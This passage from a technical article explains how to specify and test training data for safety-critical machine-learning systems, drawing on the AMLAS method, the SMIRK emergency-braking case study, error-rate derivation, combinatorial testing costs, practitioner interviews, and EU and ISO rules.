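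The first stage can make the later ones much easier. For example, a cancer classifier's acceptable miss rate is higher if a doctor independently checks every scan. The second stage turns a goal such as "identify pedestrians" into a measurable requirement, which must account for how much harm each mistake does. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph, for instance, is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

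Hawkins and colleagues then require a data specification to address four criteria.

| Criterion | What the specification must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended use | Only X-rays from the types of machine that UK hospitals use |
| Completeness | Which variations in use the data must include | Road images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lighting |
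| Accuracy | How correct the labels must be, and by what rule people assign them | Mark a pedestrian's position at the point closest to the road |
| Balance | What share of the data each group must have | Enough women in a data set for predicting kidney failure |

The last example comes from a kidney model built by the AI company DeepMind, whose data were 93.6% from male patients. The data include women, so they might pass a careless check for completeness, but they include too few to show how well the model works for women. The accuracy criterion matters just as much. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

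AMLAS does not give a general figure for how many examples are enough or how many errors are acceptable. It takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety analysis of the whole system, so its results can be no more reliable than that analysis.

### Checking an existing data set against the requirements

Several of the same researchers had tried an earlier version of the method on a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in Britain by day. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) began with the requirement that the car stop if someone is crossing. They concluded that a car travelling at 60 km/h must recognise pedestrians from 50 metres away. At their assumed braking rate, the car would stop in about 25 metres, which leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for the system to react.

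They ended up with 17 numbered requirements, 14 of them about data, and compared these with JAAD, a public collection of videos of pedestrians. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they did not include every type of British crossing. They also showed no fog, no running pedestrians and nobody with an umbrella. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to make its decision.

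The classifier that Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD missed 29% of pedestrians on average across a range of alarm thresholds. It missed 47% of pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, who are usually further away, and 62% of those who were also more than three-quarters hidden. Comparing JAAD with a written list also showed that it lacked fog and umbrellas, which a test on held-out JAAD videos could not have shown.

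### A complete safety case: SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to an emergency braking system called SMIRK and published its software, data and safety case. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object that the simulated car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", then blocks the braking if the object looks too different from those in the training data.

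The hazard analysis identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. Either could kill someone, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and cannot prevent needless braking. This is why the safety cage does not brake for unfamiliar objects. That default would be much harder to defend in a car without a driver.

To keep the task manageable, Borg and colleagues restricted SMIRK to clear daytime weather on country roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They then listed the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and distance as the factors that could still vary. The simulator ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, for a total of 4,928, and another 100 with cones, cubes and other objects. Three figures supplied data for training, two for the developers' test set, and three for a final test by engineers who had not helped build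 the network.

In Sweden, men make up 57% of pedestrians killed by vehicles, and women 31%. Borg and colleagues roughly followed these figures when setting the proportions of men and women in their data, but raised the women's share to 37.5% so that the network would not learn to recognise men better than women.

The final test gave these results.

| Requirement | Limit | First network alone | With the safety cage |
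|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network met the limit on false positives only with the safety cage, but the cage also rejected many detections of real pedestrians and raised the miss rate within 50 metres about 18-fold. The last row has two limits because the specification and the test report differ. The specification requires that 99% of runs have no more than one miss, so 1% can fail, while the report compares the result with 3%. With the cage, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

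Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their results show why step 5 needs a limit for each region. The three figures in the final test were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The training figures wore casual or office clothes, so the cage presumably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the roughly 92,600 images within 50 metres. The miss rate for the construction worker was therefore above 8%, over the limit of 7%, although the average over all three figures was 3.2%.

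The miss rate was even higher for pedestrians who were only partly in the picture, at 22% (226 misses in 1,031 images). The specification required the data to include different degrees of occlusion but did not set a number of examples. A group of about 1,000 images out of 209,000 has almost no effect on the overall score.

The researchers also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It started braking as early as possible in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car driving at 58 km/h, and braking barely reduced the speed before impact. Better data for the classifier would not have prevented that collision.

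### Deriving an error rate from an acceptable accident rate

SMIRK's limit of 93% is weakly justified. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed that the network could reach it in their simulator. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive such a figure from the harm instead.

The example is an aircraft system that watches for "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the pilots. The pilots also look for these signs themselves, so the safety analysis classes a failure of the warning as minor and allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among all the parts that could fail and assumes an average of two signs per flight. The sign detector may then fail to report a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations.

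The detector's network sees 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the detector reports the sign if the network recognises it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. This chance reaches the limit of 0.02% when p is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, and at that rate the chance of failure is about 0.005%. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 operations.

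Pai also calculates that the test needs 26,393 independent images to measure the miss rate precisely enough. With that many, the chance of an error larger than 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, is at most 0.1%.

The independence assumption is weak because the 12 images show the same sign from almost the same angle. Pai accepts that misses will be correlated and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the targets but not for verifying them. Suppose a network recognises 90% of signs in every image and the other 10%, perhaps faded ones, in none. Its miss rate per image is 10%, but the detector fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Engineers therefore have to test complete approaches to signs as well as single images. By the rule of three, they need 15,000 approaches without a failure to show that the detector meets the limit.

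### The cost of covering every combination

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four distances, give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Showing an error rate below 0.1% in one combination takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, so covering all of them takes about 12 million tests.

Even this gives 95% confidence only for each combination separately. A classifier slightly over the limit in every combination would still pass in about 205 of the 4,096 by chance. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, engineers need about 11,300 tests for each, or 46 million in total.

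Spreading 3,000 tests evenly over all the combinations would require far less testing, but it would support a claim only about the average error rate. A classifier that always failed in one combination and nowhere else would have an average of 0.024%, well under the limit.

Engineers have several ways to reduce the number of combinations, each of which replaces tests with an assumption.

| Method | Combinations left to test | What engineers then assume |
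|---|---|---|
| Restrict use so that two of the factors have only one value | 256 | The system never operates in other conditions |
| Merge similar values until each factor has three | 729 | The classifier does equally well throughout each merged group |
| Test every pair of values at least once | about 20 | No failure depends on three or more factors together |

The third method, pairwise or combinatorial testing, requires the fewest tests. Each scenario fixes all six factors and therefore covers 15 pairs of values, so about 20 scenarios can cover all 240 pairs. With 3,000 tests per scenario, the total falls from 12 million to about 60,000. But these 20 scenarios include at most 400 of the 1,280 possible triples. If the classifier fails only for children in dark coats at dusk, pairwise testing could easily miss the failure.

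Borg and colleagues used all three methods for SMIRK. After restricting the driving conditions and merging values (for instance, every distance under 25 metres became "close"), they had 2,430 combinations, which they cut to 25 by pairwise testing. These 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, although Borg and colleagues describe them that way, because six appearances and five walking directions already form 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. Only one of the 25 scenarios has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car.

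A simulator makes each test easier to run and supplies the label automatically, but it does not reduce the number of tests. Engineers must also assume that its images resemble real ones closely enough. Borg and colleagues found this assumption hardest to make for images without pedestrians, because their simulated road contained only the objects they had put there and real roads contain many other things.

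Setting different limits for different regions can reduce the number of tests more than any of these methods, without assuming anything about the classifier. If only 100 of the 4,096 combinations could lead to a death and an error rate of 5% is acceptable in the rest, the 12 million tests fall to about 540,000. Engineers have to justify that division in the threat model, and they will usually know more about which conditions are dangerous than about which factors a neural network combines.

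### What practitioners find difficult

Engineers in industry often work without a specification of this kind. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked on machine learning for critical systems. Most came from five companies, in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups and checked the themes in a workshop.

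Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied the data must be or criteria for when a data set is complete. One had instructions to collect images "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four reported that their companies had no guidelines for selecting data, which the study attributes partly to unwritten habits that had developed over time.

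Some teams also worked in the opposite order, basing the intended conditions of use on the available data, which is one of the 17 challenges. This is reasonable if the company then restricts the product to those conditions, but dangerous if it sells the product for all roads and calls its existing images a specification.

Suppliers can make this work harder by withholding information. One interviewee described a network as a black box because its supplier would not reveal the details. The engineers therefore could not work out how the network might fail, so they could not tell which data would expose its failures. Heyn and colleagues recommend loosening the protection of such information and using a documented process to link every data requirement to a safety requirement.

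Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, especially since contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview. But a separate study, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), found much the same in group interviews with 19 people in the car industry and a workshop with 25. The participants had no coherent way to measure variation in data, and carmakers and their suppliers had not worked out how to agree on measures of data and label quality.

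These difficulties explain why the list of factors matters. People collecting images can follow a requirement for "at least 3,000 images in each of four kinds of weather", but "varying weather" is too vague to guide them. Engineers can also criticise a specific list and correct it if the four kinds turn out to be the wrong ones.

### Where to apply the cost of an error

Engineers often conclude from a hazard analysis that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The obvious response is to penalise misses more heavily during training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays and everyday photographs, weighting one category in each experiment 99 times as much as any other.

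They compared two methods. The first builds the weights into the training loss. The second trains the network without the weights to estimate how likely each category is, then applies the weights to those estimates. For example, if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the second method flags every X-ray with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia.

The researchers scored both methods on the weighted loss, which the first method had trained on directly. Averaged over five runs, the second method still did better in every experiment. For pneumonia, its weighted loss was 7% lower. The improvement in the final decisions was smaller, at 5.8% for pneumonia and about zero for two of the other three lung and heart conditions. Most estimates can change a little without crossing the decision threshold.

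Autor and colleagues explain the result by how much the network reduces its loss when it learns to tell X-rays apart. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best output is about 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These outputs are so close that training does little to improve the distinction. Without weights, the best outputs are 10% and 50%, so learning the difference reduces the loss much more.

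The experiments covered only two image collections and mostly one cost ratio. The theory also allows exceptions, since heavy weights increase the reward for learning when the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. But the result gives engineers a good reason to compare both methods on the same test. If they apply the costs after training, they can also change the error requirement without retraining, for instance when a hospital hires more staff to check alarms.

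### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act includes criteria much like those of AMLAS. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and consider the setting where people will use the system. The article does not set a number of examples or an error rate, so a developer still has to derive both. The article mostly does not apply to cars and aircraft because other EU laws govern their safety.

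The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied Article 10 to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, helps little with training data. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said the standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One explained that ISO 26262 specifies acceptable failure rates for hardware but only a development process for software. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses AI in road vehicles and covers the data sets used to train and test it. It is a voluntary specification and not yet a full international standard.

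Aviation has a similar gap. Its established software standards rely on a rigorous process to find mistakes and, by design, do not use failure probabilities. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second version of its guidance on machine learning, which proposes linking a model's performance to the aircraft's safety targets. According to Pai, the guidance does not explain how to derive one from the other. Industry committees were still writing a joint standard in 2025.

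A developer who follows all these documents therefore still has to choose the numbers. The documents are most useful for making the developer write down the reasons for a choice, so that someone else can check those reasons.

### Hazards that adapt

Borg and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their safety case, following ISO 21448, a car standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not attacks. Leaving attacks out simplifies the work a great deal, because accidental hazards such as fog do not become more common when a classifier handles them badly. A list of factors for accidental hazards can still go out of date, as when electric scooters appeared in cities, but such changes are usually gradual and visible in traffic.

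An attacker looks for whatever the list leaves out, so each method of reducing the number of tests creates a weakness. If engineers tested a malware scanner only on common file types, an attacker can choose a rare one. If they tested every pair of factors, the attacker can look for three that cause a failure together. None of the 12 million tests covers an attack that uses a factor nobody listed, such as a stolen signing key.

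The six steps still apply to threats, but several need different content. The first step has to cover the attackers' abilities as well as the harm. Engineers should date the list of factors and make someone responsible for revising it after a successful attack or when a new hacking tool appears. The error requirement should set a maximum number of successful attackers or a minimum time for an attack to succeed. The testers should be new people who do not know which factors the engineers considered.

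Engineers also need to plan how quickly they can change the data. Written categories like those behind Anthropic's misuse classifiers make this fairly quick, but for malware, analysts may have to collect and label programs by hand. If doing this and retraining the scanner takes two weeks, attackers can use a new trick for at least that long, even if the scanner's measured error rate was low before.
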